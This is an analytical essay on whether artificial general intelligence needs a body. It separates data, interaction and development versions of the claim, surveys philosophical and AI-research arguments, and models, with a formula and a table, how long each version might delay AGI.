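# Does general intelligence need a body? Strong and weak versions of the claim, and how long each would delay AGI

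## Where the idea that intelligence needs a body comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches humans across very many kinds of task, but researchers disagree about which tasks count. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) describes AGI as the ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a wide array of tasks as flexibly as humans and animals do. An older definition, which *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces to Peter Voss and others in 2002, requires a system that learns in real time, runs on its own and can accomplish any cognitive task. A machine that did a lawyer's whole job through a computer but could not cook dinner might meet the second definition and fail the first. "Cognitive AGI" here means AGI judged only on computer work. The disputed claim is that a machine needs a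 body, or something that bodies provide, even to do the lawyer's job. Nobody disputes that it needs some kind of body to cook dinner.

The claim matters now because the most capable general-purpose systems, language models, were trained mostly on text. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers collect an enormous body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text, and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually did. After training on many sentences about jugs and glasses, the model gives "full" a high probability after "she poured until the glass was". Paolo and colleagues call this training static, because engineers fix the material beforehand and nothing the model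 does changes what it gets next. That is true of the first and largest stage, but in later stages developers do train models on responses to their own output, and many models now take in pictures and sound as well.

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. The term can be applied very broadly. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, note that every intelligent system has a body in a minimal sense, since even a data centre is a physical thing. They ask whether the body plays a substantive role. Paolo and colleagues count even a network router that senses traffic and adapts to it as embodied. Sensorimotor data are records of what a body sensed, with or without records of the movements it made. Examples include video from a camera on a toddler's head and a log of the joint angles and forces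 in a robot's arm.

### From Turing to Brooks

The question dates back to the beginning of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and he ended by asking where to start. He wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English, pointing things out and naming them as one does for a child. He did not know which approach was right and thought both were worth trying.

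Turing's second route requires senses and a teacher, but he doesn't mention limbs. Elsewhere in the essay, he suggests building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and says not to worry too much about legs or eyes. He cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some means of two-way communication between teacher and pupil.

Turing had already discussed the question in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which later writers have interpreted differently. Jiang and colleagues credit it with the view that true machine intelligence must develop through physical engagement with the world. The passages quoted in Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) support a weaker claim, that a machine would need a body for at least some fields, such as learning languages. Turing set that work aside because it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense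 organs and locomotion to be feasible". He preferred games and codebreaking because they required little contact with the outside world. On Brooks's reading, Turing left the body out because of the limits of 1940s equipment, and the field later mistook this technical reason for a principle.

For the next few decades most AI researchers took the abstract route, writing programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this kind of program in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people recognise things by first forming a rough expectation of the whole, rather than by ticking off features. That expectation determines what they take the details to be. Someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes, for a moment, neither. The drinker can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour only after recognising it as milk.

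Dreyfus then located this expectation in the body, drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. To feel silk as silk, a person has to move their hand in a certain way and be ready for a certain result. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until control passes to the body, and the driver is then no longer following rules, even quickly. Bodily skill also carries over from one organ to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or even eye. He thought a digital computer can do none of this, because it must take in every item of information explicitly or not at all and build the whole from the parts. Since he held that recognising patterns is a bodily skill and that all intelligent behaviour rests on it, he concluded that whether AI is possible depends on whether an artificial embodied agent is possible. Wheels and mechanical arms would not be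 enough if the same sort of program controlled them, but he allowed that a machine made of parts sufficiently like ours might succeed.

Much of Dreyfus's evidence has not lasted. His leading case was speech recognition. Machines of the time could tell apart between 20 and 100 sound patterns, and he judged further progress towards an automatic typist unlikely. Dictation software is now ordinary, and it runs on digital computers that have no bodily skills. It learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so his complaint about explicit rules has held up much better than his claim about bodies. Some contemporaries were scornful even then. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a reply to Dreyfus's earlier articles, the computer scientist Seymour Papert ridiculed the idea that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough for ping-pong. Dreyfus still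 kept a version of the ping-pong argument in the book.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) raises a different concern, about meaning. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never reaches anything the characters stand for. Grounding is the missing connection between symbols and things. Harnad adds in a footnote that the task would be just as impossible with the entire body of Chinese literature to hand. He was writing about systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, which language models are not, but the footnote concerns what the learner has to learn from, and in that respect the learner clearly resembles a model trained on text.

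In his remedy, a system would keep analogue copies of what reaches its sensory surfaces, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. These copies are enough to tell two views apart, but to identify a horse, the system must also filter them down to the features that reliably distinguish horses from things it might confuse them with. A neural network could learn this filter from examples, with feedback giving the correct name. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, other words can be grounded by description alone. Someone who knows horses and stripes, and has been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. Most words in a language can therefore be grounded through a modest number of words tied directly to sensation.

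Harnad also says that grounding is strictly a problem for modelling the human mind, not for AI in general, a limit that people who cite him often leave out. If symbols alone produced all the performance that engineers want, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suggests that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Since the usual definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, the dictionary argument does not by itself show that a machine trained only on text cannot reach AGI.

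Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the idea through engineering. Shakey, a mobile robot built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed the room, built a model of it, planned its actions using the model, and then moved. Shakey and its successors were very slow, even with the most powerful computers available and surroundings specially arranged for them. In some of Shakey's trials a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, but usually only about once in a run of many hours. Brooks built robots without a central model. Separate modules each produced a piece of behaviour directly from the sensors, and coherent action emerged as the modules worked side by side in the world. He argued that a complete internal model is impossible to obtain and unnecessary for acting competently. He named two requirements. "Situatedness" means that the here and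 now of the world, not an abstract description of it, directly influences what the robot does. "Embodiment", in his use, means that the robot's actions immediately affect what it senses.

Brooks extends the argument to human-level thought by appealing to evolution. Human intelligence evolved, much of what underlies it is present in other animals, and studying that foundation "may well provide constraints" on how higher thought is organised. That is a good reason to build robots, but it does not show that general intelligence requires them. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts the aim of studying complete agents in real environments but denies that the environments must be physical. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are cheaper. If the reply is right, a program could act and encounter the results of its actions, which is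 much of what Brooks wanted, without having a body in the everyday sense.

### Three claims in one slogan

Harnad, Brooks, Dreyfus and Turing are all cited for the view that intelligence needs a body, but they asked for different things. Harnad's mechanism needs sensory input paired with names. It would work no matter who aimed the camera, although he does speak of a history of "behavioral interactions" with objects and expects movement to matter as much as sensation. Brooks wanted the robot's own actions to change what it senses next, which a stock of recordings can't provide. Dreyfus wanted skills that an agent acquires through its own practice, in something close to a human body. Turing's second route involves teaching a machine much as a child is taught.

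Developmental psychologists have since given childhood a larger role than Turing did. Jiang and colleagues summarise Linda Smith's 2005 "embodiment hypothesis" as the claim that human thinking emerges from continuous interaction with the physical world. In a talk reported by Millhouse and colleagues, Smith added that the stages of an infant's physical growth direct its gaze and behaviour, and so shape what it learns and when.

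The talk was part of a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute in April 2022, where the disagreement became explicit. Hardly anyone there doubted that bodies play a large part in human development. Several participants proposed recording what infants see and hear and training an AI system on the recordings, so that it could learn from the infants' exploration without doing its own. Some were optimistic. Smith thought it might work but might not produce an infant's general capacity for learning. Others doubted that second-hand data could ever match a learner's own, arguing that a learner has to intervene in the world to test ideas about cause and effect. The participants disagreed about AI despite largely agreeing about human development because the slogan contains at least three separate claims.

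The *data thesis* is the claim that general intelligence needs sensorimotor data, whoever recorded it. The *interaction thesis* is the claim that the learner must itself act in real time and meet the consequences. The *development thesis* is the claim that the learner must pass through an ordered history of growth and experience. (Each leaves open whether "needs" and "must" rule out every possible machine or only the ones people are likely to build.)

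Suppose a machine must understand pouring water, including that a tilted jug empties, that a glass can overflow, and that a full jug is harder to hold steady than an empty one. If the data thesis is right, the machine could learn this without ever touching a jug, from recordings of people and other robots pouring, perhaps with the angle and force of the hand at each moment. Under the interaction thesis, recordings would not be enough. The machine would have to pour for itself, see the water rising faster than it predicted, and straighten the jug in time or spill. Under the development thesis, it would also have to grow up handling liquids, splashing before it could grip a cup and gripping cups before it could pour, with someone nearby to say "careful" and "full" at the right moments. Each stage would prepare it for the next.

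Recent advocates of embodied AI tend to combine several of these requirements. Paolo and colleagues want agents that continuously observe, interact with and learn from the real world, and argue that only such agents can reach true understanding. Jiang and colleagues call the combination of "dynamic learning and real-world interaction" essential for getting from today's specialised systems to AGI. Combining the requirements is fine for a research programme but makes forecasting difficult, because they take different amounts of time to meet. Many people can record data in parallel, but a learner that must act for itself has to wait for the physical result of each action, and one that must grow up has to go through its stages in order. The forecasting question is therefore when AGI would arrive if each claim, taken separately, were true.

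## What it means to say that a body is necessary

Each of the three theses uses the word "needs" or "must", which has a strong and a weak sense. *Strong necessity* means that no possible system could be generally intelligent without the ingredient. *Weak necessity* means that such a system is possible, but that people will not in practice build AGI without it. In the data thesis's example of a machine that must understand pouring water, strong necessity means that no machine could understand an overflowing glass from written descriptions alone, however many it read and however well it reasoned. Weak necessity means that some enormous text-trained system could work it out, but that engineers will succeed with video long before anyone succeeds without it.

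A single counterexample refutes a claim of strong necessity, even if it is a machine that nobody could afford to build. A claim of weak necessity can still be true after that, because it concerns what engineers will manage with the money, data and methods they have. It can also stop being true, since a method that nobody has today may be common in five years. If either claim is true, nobody will build AGI without the ingredient. Philosophers have mostly argued about the strong claim, but the weak claim alone is enough for a forecaster to predict a delay, so refuting the strong claim does not settle when AGI will arrive.

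### Whether thinking requires sensing

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) challenges the strong claim in its most general form. He criticizes a popular argument that language models do not think because genuine thought requires senses, which they lack. He finds versions of this argument in Harnad, in the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, and in an essay co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which calls the models' common sense "skin deep". The key premise, which Chalmers names the "sense-thought thesis", is that, necessarily, anything that thinks at some time was able to sense at that time or earlier.

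The words "or earlier" make this version of the thesis past-directed, so it allows for a person who goes blind at forty and can still think about colours. A present-directed version, closer to Aristotle, requires the thinker to have senses now, or at least capacities such as visual imagery that usually come from the senses and can outlast them. The two versions differ on a being that springs into existence as an exact duplicate of someone who has lost their senses, because it has the imagery but has never sensed anything.

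Chalmers takes this case from a 1966 article by Peter Unger and treats it as a philosopher's puzzle, but it is routine for machines. Engineers can train a neural network on a robot's camera feed, copy the trained weights onto a computer with no camera, and run the copy. The copy has never sensed anything, but it keeps whatever the original learned by sensing. Anyone who accepts that the copy could be generally intelligent must reject the claim that each intelligent machine needs its own body, though they may still think that a body had to be involved at some point.

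The thesis can also be about humans only or about every possible thinker. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted it for humans but not for every thinker, because they believed that angels think without senses. Chalmers thinks a human born without any senses, including the bodily ones, would very probably never learn to think, though he knows of no such case. Even Helen Keller had touch, taste and smell, and she was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers argues against the version about every possible thinker, because only that version applies to AI.

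To be fair to his opponents, he makes the thesis as easy to satisfy as he can. Sensing normally brings in information from outside, involves felt experience, and represents things in an analogue way, as a picture does, and he counts any one of these as enough. He also counts the bodily senses, and says his arguments work equally well against people who ground thought in movement.

Chalmers needs only one possible thinker that has never sensed, which he calls a "pure thinker". The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a "floating man" who comes into being fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought this man would still be certain that he existed. The floating man has senses, though he isn't using them, so Chalmers turns to an AI system with no inputs or outputs. It thinks only about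 arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference.

The argument could fail, mainly if thinking has a hidden essence. Chemists found that water is H2O, so a clear liquid made of something else would not be water, however similar it looked. Researchers might likewise find that all real thinking involves some state that requires senses. The arithmetic machine would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He considers five theories that might identify this essence.

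| Theory | What all thinking would have to involve | His reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation inside every concept | Plausible for "red" but not for "two"; the evidence on abstract subjects such as mathematics favours non-sensory representation |
| Externalism | Relations to the thinker's surroundings | Plausible for "water", but no reason to deny that a solitary thinker could think that two plus two is four |
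| Extended mind | Active use of tools outside the head | The standard argument, which he wrote with Andy Clark, assumes that some thinking happens without tools |
| Embodied mind | Processes in the body | Recent reviews support this for some thought only |
| Enactive mind | Motor action | Arithmetic may need mental acts, but hardly the ability to move |

Each theory is plausible for some thoughts but much less plausible for all of them. He calls these the "weak" and "strong" forms of each theory, which is a different use of the words from the one above. He admits that his survey is brief and that a deeper essence might still be found. An opponent can also object that we are really picturing a machine shuffling symbols, and that calling this thought assumes the conclusion. This dispute matters a good deal to philosophers but little to forecasters, because a machine that did a lawyer's whole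 job would still meet the usual definitions of AGI, even if it wasn't really thinking.

The limits on what a pure thinker could think are more useful for the question of AGI. Chalmers concedes that it could not fully grasp colour, pain or loudness, or ideas tied to bodily action such as walking and dancing, and that it would not know how to ride a bicycle. Space is a harder case, because he suspects that part of our idea of it comes from perception, but a pure thinker could still have a mathematical conception of it. It would also have trouble thinking about particular things it has no connection to, such as Barack Obama.

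Giving the system written language restores some of this, however. People who have met Obama talk about him, others repeat what they say, and a system that receives the words can think about him much as someone who has only read about him in newspapers can. It still has only a partial grasp of colour, bodily action and, arguably, space.

Those gaps might not show up in computer work. Chalmers uses the thought experiment of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she gains an experience and a concept, but if she reasons perfectly, it isn't clear that she can now answer any question she couldn't answer before. He adds that versions of GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) with and without image input got very similar marks on law exams and other standardised tests.

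He acknowledges that the text-only version had read a vast amount written by people who could see. If that is why it did so well, its scores are evidence against the need for senses of its own, but not against the need for information that somebody's senses once gathered.

### Whether intelligence requires a body or only grounding

A defender of embodiment can accept Chalmers's pure thinker and still insist that *general* intelligence requires a body, since an arithmetic machine sealed off from the world is a long way from AGI. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue against this in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as whatever gives symbols consistent meanings by tying them to something outside the symbols. Harnad wanted those ties to run through sensory surfaces, but Ma and Narayanan allow them to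 run through anything with stable rules. For example, a program that issues the command "delete" and then finds the file gone has such a tie.

1. Any system that has motivation, can predict, understands causality and learns from experience is intelligent.
2. Motivation requires grounding but not a body.
3. Prediction requires neither.
4. Understanding causality requires acting in an environment with consistent rules, which can be digital.
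5. Learning from experience requires grounded feedback and a way of improving, and both can be digital.
6. So intelligence does not require a body.

Motivation, in premise 2, means ranking states of the world as better or worse. A system that only predicts symbols learns which symbols go together but has no reason to prefer any of them, so the ranking must come from outside. Some biologists and neuroscientists would say it comes from the body, because intelligence grew out of organisms' efforts to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a very hard, long-running goal in a changing world, and that a rich enough digital world could provide equally hard goals. For premise 3, they point to language models that predict text very well from its statistics alone and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

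Premise 4 concedes more than the paper's title suggests. A program that only observes symbols cannot find out which changes its own actions would bring about. It has to act and see what happens. That is most of the interaction thesis, with digital consequences allowed in place of physical ones, and it is close to what *Intelligence without Robots* said in reply to Brooks. In support of premise 5 Ma and Narayanan cite programs that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by trial and error, without touching a board. (They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is a poor example, since it learned mostly from shapes that laboratories had already worked out.)

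The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Ma and Narayanan argue that a system with all four properties would satisfy each of five published definitions of intelligence. One, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An older one, by the psychologist David Wechsler, describes it as a "global capacity" to act purposefully, think rationally and deal with one's environment.

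But all four properties come in degrees and can be confined to one subject. A chess program trained against itself aims to win, predicts replies, finds out which moves lead to which positions, and improves with practice. It has a fair claim to all four properties, though only in chess. Legg and Hutter's definition also requires a wide range of environments. Ma and Narayanan assert that goal-setting, exploration and learning can achieve that range, which a defender of embodiment would dispute. Ma and Narayanan's argument shows that these definitions of intelligence do not include having a body, but definitions cannot establish how capable a system without one would become.

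A smaller gap is that even if each property can exist without a body, one system may not be able to have all four at a useful level without one. Ma and Narayanan try to fill this gap with a thought experiment about a language model that must earn a certain sum of money online by a deadline. It sells code fixes, data processing and small software tools that it builds, and shifts its effort towards whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past bot checks, but contributes no ideas. The agent, "if implemented optimally", could handle arbitrarily complex tasks as well as that human could. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of optimal implementation, but a coherent description of a bodiless worker is still a reasonable case against strong necessity.

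They largely concede weak necessity. They expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is so hard to build. They say a system could in principle learn physical intuition from images and sound, and that AI systems have already learned about gravity from visual input alone. But they add that embodied experience may be the only tractable way to acquire such intuition in full. Their position is therefore compatible with a long wait for embodiment, even though the paper's title flatly rejects it.

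But the reason they give for the first concession is odd, because their own imagined agent works on the internet, which already exists and doesn't have to be simulated. If the internet is a rich enough environment for intelligence, the difficulty of simulating kitchens need not cause any delay. If it isn't, the thought experiment is much less persuasive than they suggest.

### The case that AGI requires embodiment

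Definitions of embodiment differ on whether a simulated kitchen would count as giving a machine a body. Ma and Narayanan's definition excludes it because a simulated robot has no spatial presence in the physical world, although they also use the phrase "virtual embodiment". Tan and Jaiswal's definition in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (2023) includes it because it covers sensorimotor engagement with a physical or virtual environment. AGI developed in a simulated kitchen would therefore be consistent with both positions.

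Tan and Jaiswal accept that many individual abilities need no body, because existing systems already show human-level performance without one. But they claim that general intelligence as a whole cannot emerge without a body. One of their reasons is that people want AGI for general-purpose robots, which only makes physical work part of the definition of AGI. Their other reasons concern thinking itself. They argue that even an abstract plan has to respect physical limits, so a system cannot plan a feasible route through a building without understanding headroom and how much weight a floor will bear.

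They also argue that language leaves too much out. The sentence "pork belly can be eaten" leaves unstated that someone must have cooked the meat and kept it clean, and that the eater must have no allergy or religious objection. A version that spelled out every condition would be unusable. Similarly, any explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on other people having eaten bananas of about that colour without harm.

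The banana example supports a weaker claim than it is meant to. Somebody had to eat the bananas, but a machine could learn the result from what the eaters wrote or from labelled photographs. Likewise, an architect uses drawings and load tables to plan routes through buildings that do not exist yet. These cases show that the knowledge began with someone's body, which supports the data thesis at most, and perhaps only the need for plenty of text by people with bodies.

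The pork belly example is better because writers do leave out what every reader with a body already knows, so a system trained on text could have gaps in that knowledge. Only experiments can show how large the gaps are and how much a system can infer from the rest of its training text.

Much of the paper is instead about what would convince people that a system is AGI. No test for AGI is generally accepted, so Tan and Jaiswal treat whether a system has achieved it as a subjective judgement. They predict that most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced until an AI has run a robot in uncontrolled, real-world conditions for an extended period. They may well be right about the researchers, but a machine could be able to do the work years before experts agree that it is generally intelligent, and law firms would not wait for that agreement before using it. Part of their case also rests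 on how badly the language models of 2023 did on tests of common sense, and such results quickly go out of date.

Subhomoy Bakshi, writing more recently, is sympathetic to embodiment but stops short of their conclusion. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including embodiment, and examines the main ones through AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi is skeptical of language models and argues that neither bigger models nor any single advance can produce AGI. But Bakshi also concludes that it "goes beyond the available evidence" to say that nothing without a body could be generally intelligent. Bakshi argues instead that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot.

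The evidence behind this is mostly about people. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract ideas out of bodily ones, treating understanding as grasping and "more" as "up". The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who could still reason logically but no longer received the bodily signals that normally accompany a choice, and they made systematically poor decisions. Bakshi says that humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study. To avoid mistaking human quirks for requirements, he keeps a constraint only if a system without it would fail across "some non-trivial class of domains", which is much easier to show than that the system would not be intelligent at all.

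The argument from law is less convincing. Bakshi observes that trespass and battery presuppose someone with a body that others can move or harm. This is a good reason to doubt that a program could be a victim of battery, but it doesn't show that a program would be a poor lawyer in a battery case.

Bakshi also argues that today's robots do not yet meet the requirement. Recent robot-control models train on real recordings of robots moving, but they still learn what words such as "cup" and "gently" mean mostly from text and images on the web. Bakshi calls this a "developmental inversion", because engineers add the body at the end, whereas a child starts with one. The inversion matters only if the order of learning affects what a machine can eventually do, and the evidence that it does comes from children. If it does matter, recordings will not fix it, and the complaint belongs to the development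 thesis.

### What AI mathematics shows

We can now test the broadest reading of the strong claim, that all thinking depends on a body, in a way that Dreyfus and Harnad could not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which is about 150 years old, is roughly that the primes are spread out as regularly as possible. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

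A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools had also confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis and not something similar.

A person with a body, Levent Alpöge, took part in this work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of what he did. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right analogue of that setting. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. Among other things, Claude proposed how many times to repeat the central construction, a suggestion that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The work was a collaboration,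 but Claude contributed original ideas as well as labour.

Other results from the same autumn involved much less human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who compared Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Not all the AI proofs are too long for anyone to follow, either. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts had unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

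After this, it is very hard to maintain, as Dreyfus did, that all thought rests on bodily skill. Someone could still say that Claude was "schminking" rather than thinking, but what the proof shows about the regularity of the primes would be true either way.

However, the proofs do not show that a pure thinker could be intelligent, because language models have inputs. They learned from text by people with bodies, and many also learned from pictures. The results count against the idea that a machine must move through the physical world, or grow up in it, before it can think at a high level. They leave open whether it needs records of people's experience. They also fit Ma and Narayanan's view rather well, since a proof checker is an environment with perfectly consistent rules, where a system can try something and see whether it worked.

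Defenders of embodiment will reasonably reply that mathematics is not general competence. Mathematics is probably the subject in which a body helps least, because definitions determine its objects and a checker can confirm a finished proof without observing the world. No comparable check exists for a negotiation or a medical diagnosis. Tan and Jaiswal made the point in 2023, when they wrote that even superhuman performance on highly intellectual tasks would not amount to AGI. They noted that not everyone could pass the American bar exam, but billions of people find their way around and feed themselves every day.

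The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and a famous problem about them had gone unsolved for decades. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that OpenAI released a solution in September and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. This goes a step beyond arithmetic because fluid flow involves space, and Chalmers had avoided resting his case on geometry because thinking about space might depend on perceiving it. He did allow that a thinker without senses could understand space mathematically, which may be all the problem requires, but that understanding would not show a machine how far to tilt a full jug.

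But anyone who gives this reply has given up the claim about all thinking and now defends a claim about some of it. Tilting jugs is irrelevant to cognitive AGI, so the defender has to name computer work that a system will do badly because it has never had a body, such as judging from a witness statement whether a driver could have braked in time. Such claims can be tested, but if the defender drops each task from the list once a system succeeds at it, the thesis no longer predicts anything.

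### Why a stronger claim need not mean a longer delay

A stronger claim about the need for a body doesn't imply a later date for AGI, because the delay depends on how long a body would take to supply, not on whether it is optional.

Something can be strictly necessary for general intelligence and still cause little delay if it is already available. Suppose that the data thesis is true in the strong sense, so that no possible system could be generally intelligent without sensorimotor data, and that the video people have already recorded is enough. Engineers would add that video to the training material, as many already do, and the delay might be a few months or nothing.

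Suppose that the development thesis is true only in the weak sense. A bodiless system that skips childhood could be generally intelligent, but nobody finds out how to build one. The only method that works in practice is to raise a machine through ordered stages, which take as long as they do in a person. AGI would then arrive about two decades after the first successful upbringing began, and later still if the first few attempts failed. Accepting the weak development thesis might therefore move a forecast by a generation, even though accepting the strong data thesis might give no reason to change it.

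## The steps from necessity to a later date

AGI needs electricity, but that doesn't delay it, because electricity is already available. To get from "AGI needs a body" to "AGI will come later", a forecaster has to add four premises: the ingredient that bodies provide is still missing, nothing easier to get can replace it, it will be ready later than everything else AGI needs, and people cannot speed up the work on it enough to catch up. If any of these is false, there is no delay, even if the ingredient is necessary.

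Suppose AGI needs records of touch, such as the forces on a hand as it grips a cup. Developers may already have enough of these records, just as they may already have enough video.

Even if AGI needs a particular ingredient, a substitute may be enough, because people usually describe the ingredient loosely and a cheap version may fit the description. If AGI needs "experience of contact forces", a simulated hand might provide it for the price of running a computer. A model might also learn to estimate the forces from video of fingertips flattening against a glass.

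Even if touch records are slow to arrive, they won't delay AGI if something else it needs arrives later. For example, if AGI also needs a dependable long-term memory and nobody can build one until 2040, touch records that are ready in 2035 cause no delay. People who are pessimistic about AI progress in general should therefore expect a smaller delay from embodiment. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, mostly because of economic trends and the computing power he thought it would take. On that view, roboticists have about 20 years to finish their part before it delays AGI, compared with about three for someone who expects the rest of AGI by 2029.

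The premise about catching up is separate because forecasts of when something will be ready are usually based on roughly today's level of effort. If a company lacked only touch records to build AGI, it would move money and staff to collecting them. A project that would take 50 engineers ten years might take 5,000 engineers four years, or still take nine if most of the ten years is spent waiting.

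### The arithmetic

The delay is the gap between two dates, and it cannot be negative:

Delay = max(0, date the ingredient is ready − date the rest is ready)

If everything else AGI needs is ready in 2032, a necessary ingredient that is ready in 2030 causes no delay, and one that is ready in 2038 delays AGI by six years.

Forecasters don't know either date, and subtracting one best guess from the other gives too small an answer. Suppose the rest will be ready in 2032, and the ingredient is equally likely to be ready in 2028 or 2036. If it is ready in 2028, AGI still can't arrive until 2032, so the delay is zero. If it is ready in 2036, the delay is four years. The average delay is therefore two years, even though the ingredient's average date is also 2032 and subtracting the two dates gives zero.

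The time it takes to supply the ingredient has three parts:

Time to supply = invention time + V/(N × s) + S

Invention time is how long researchers need to work out a method. *V* is the amount of experience the method requires, in years, *N* is the number of machines gathering it side by side, and *s* is their speed relative to real time. A physical robot has an *s* of 1 because the physical processes it learns from happen in real time, but a simulated robot can have an *s* in the thousands if the computer is fast enough. *S* is serial time, which extra machines cannot shorten. For example, if engineers must watch one generation of robots for six months before they can design the next, those six months are serial time.

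In a hypothetical case, the method needs 10,000 years of experience and researchers need two years to invent it. Everything else AGI requires will be ready in five years. Times in the table are in years.

| Machines (*N*) | Speed (*s*) | Gathering time, V/(N × s) | Serial time (*S*) | Time to supply | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 102.5 | 97.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
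| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 22.01 | 17.01 |

With 100 robots, gathering takes a century and the other steps add little to the total. Increasing the number to 10,000 saves 99 years, but increasing it again to a million saves less than one, because the two years of invention already make up most of the total. A hundred simulated robots running at a thousand times real speed give nearly the same total as the million real ones. When serial time is 20 years, the extra 990,000 robots make almost no difference.

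So "10,000 years of experience" sounds like a very long delay but need not be one, while 20 years of serial time sounds modest and is much harder to get rid of. (The real value of *V* is a separate question, and nobody knows it with any confidence.)

The formula can underestimate or overestimate the delay. It assumes that all the machines are available from the first day and that their experience adds up. A thousand robots pouring from identical jugs in identical kitchens would mostly repeat one another, so useful experience would grow more slowly than the number of robots. The delay can be shorter than the formula predicts if a company starts recording before it has settled on a method, because invention and data gathering then overlap. A simulation can also shorten serial time if the waiting happens inside it. At a thousand times real speed, six months of watching robots takes about four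 hours, but this saves time only if the simulation is accurate enough that nobody has to repeat the wait with real robots.

### Whether AI without a body could supply the missing part

Everything so far treats the pace of research as fixed. But AI systems without bodies already do a good deal of research, and they could work on robotics. They could invent a learning method sooner, or find one that needs less experience. They could write faster and more accurate simulators and design robots that cost less to build, so a company can afford more of them. In the formula, these changes would shorten invention time, lower *V*, and raise *N* and *s*.

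Defenders of embodiment can't dismiss this by saying that such a system would already have to be AGI. They claim that *general* intelligence needs a body, and a system can be an excellent researcher without being general. After the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to argue that a bodiless system could never contribute important ideas to robot learning.

The best evidence on how far AI has taken over research comes from AI companies studying themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were getting 3.1 working days out of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by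 themselves, for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. But people still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

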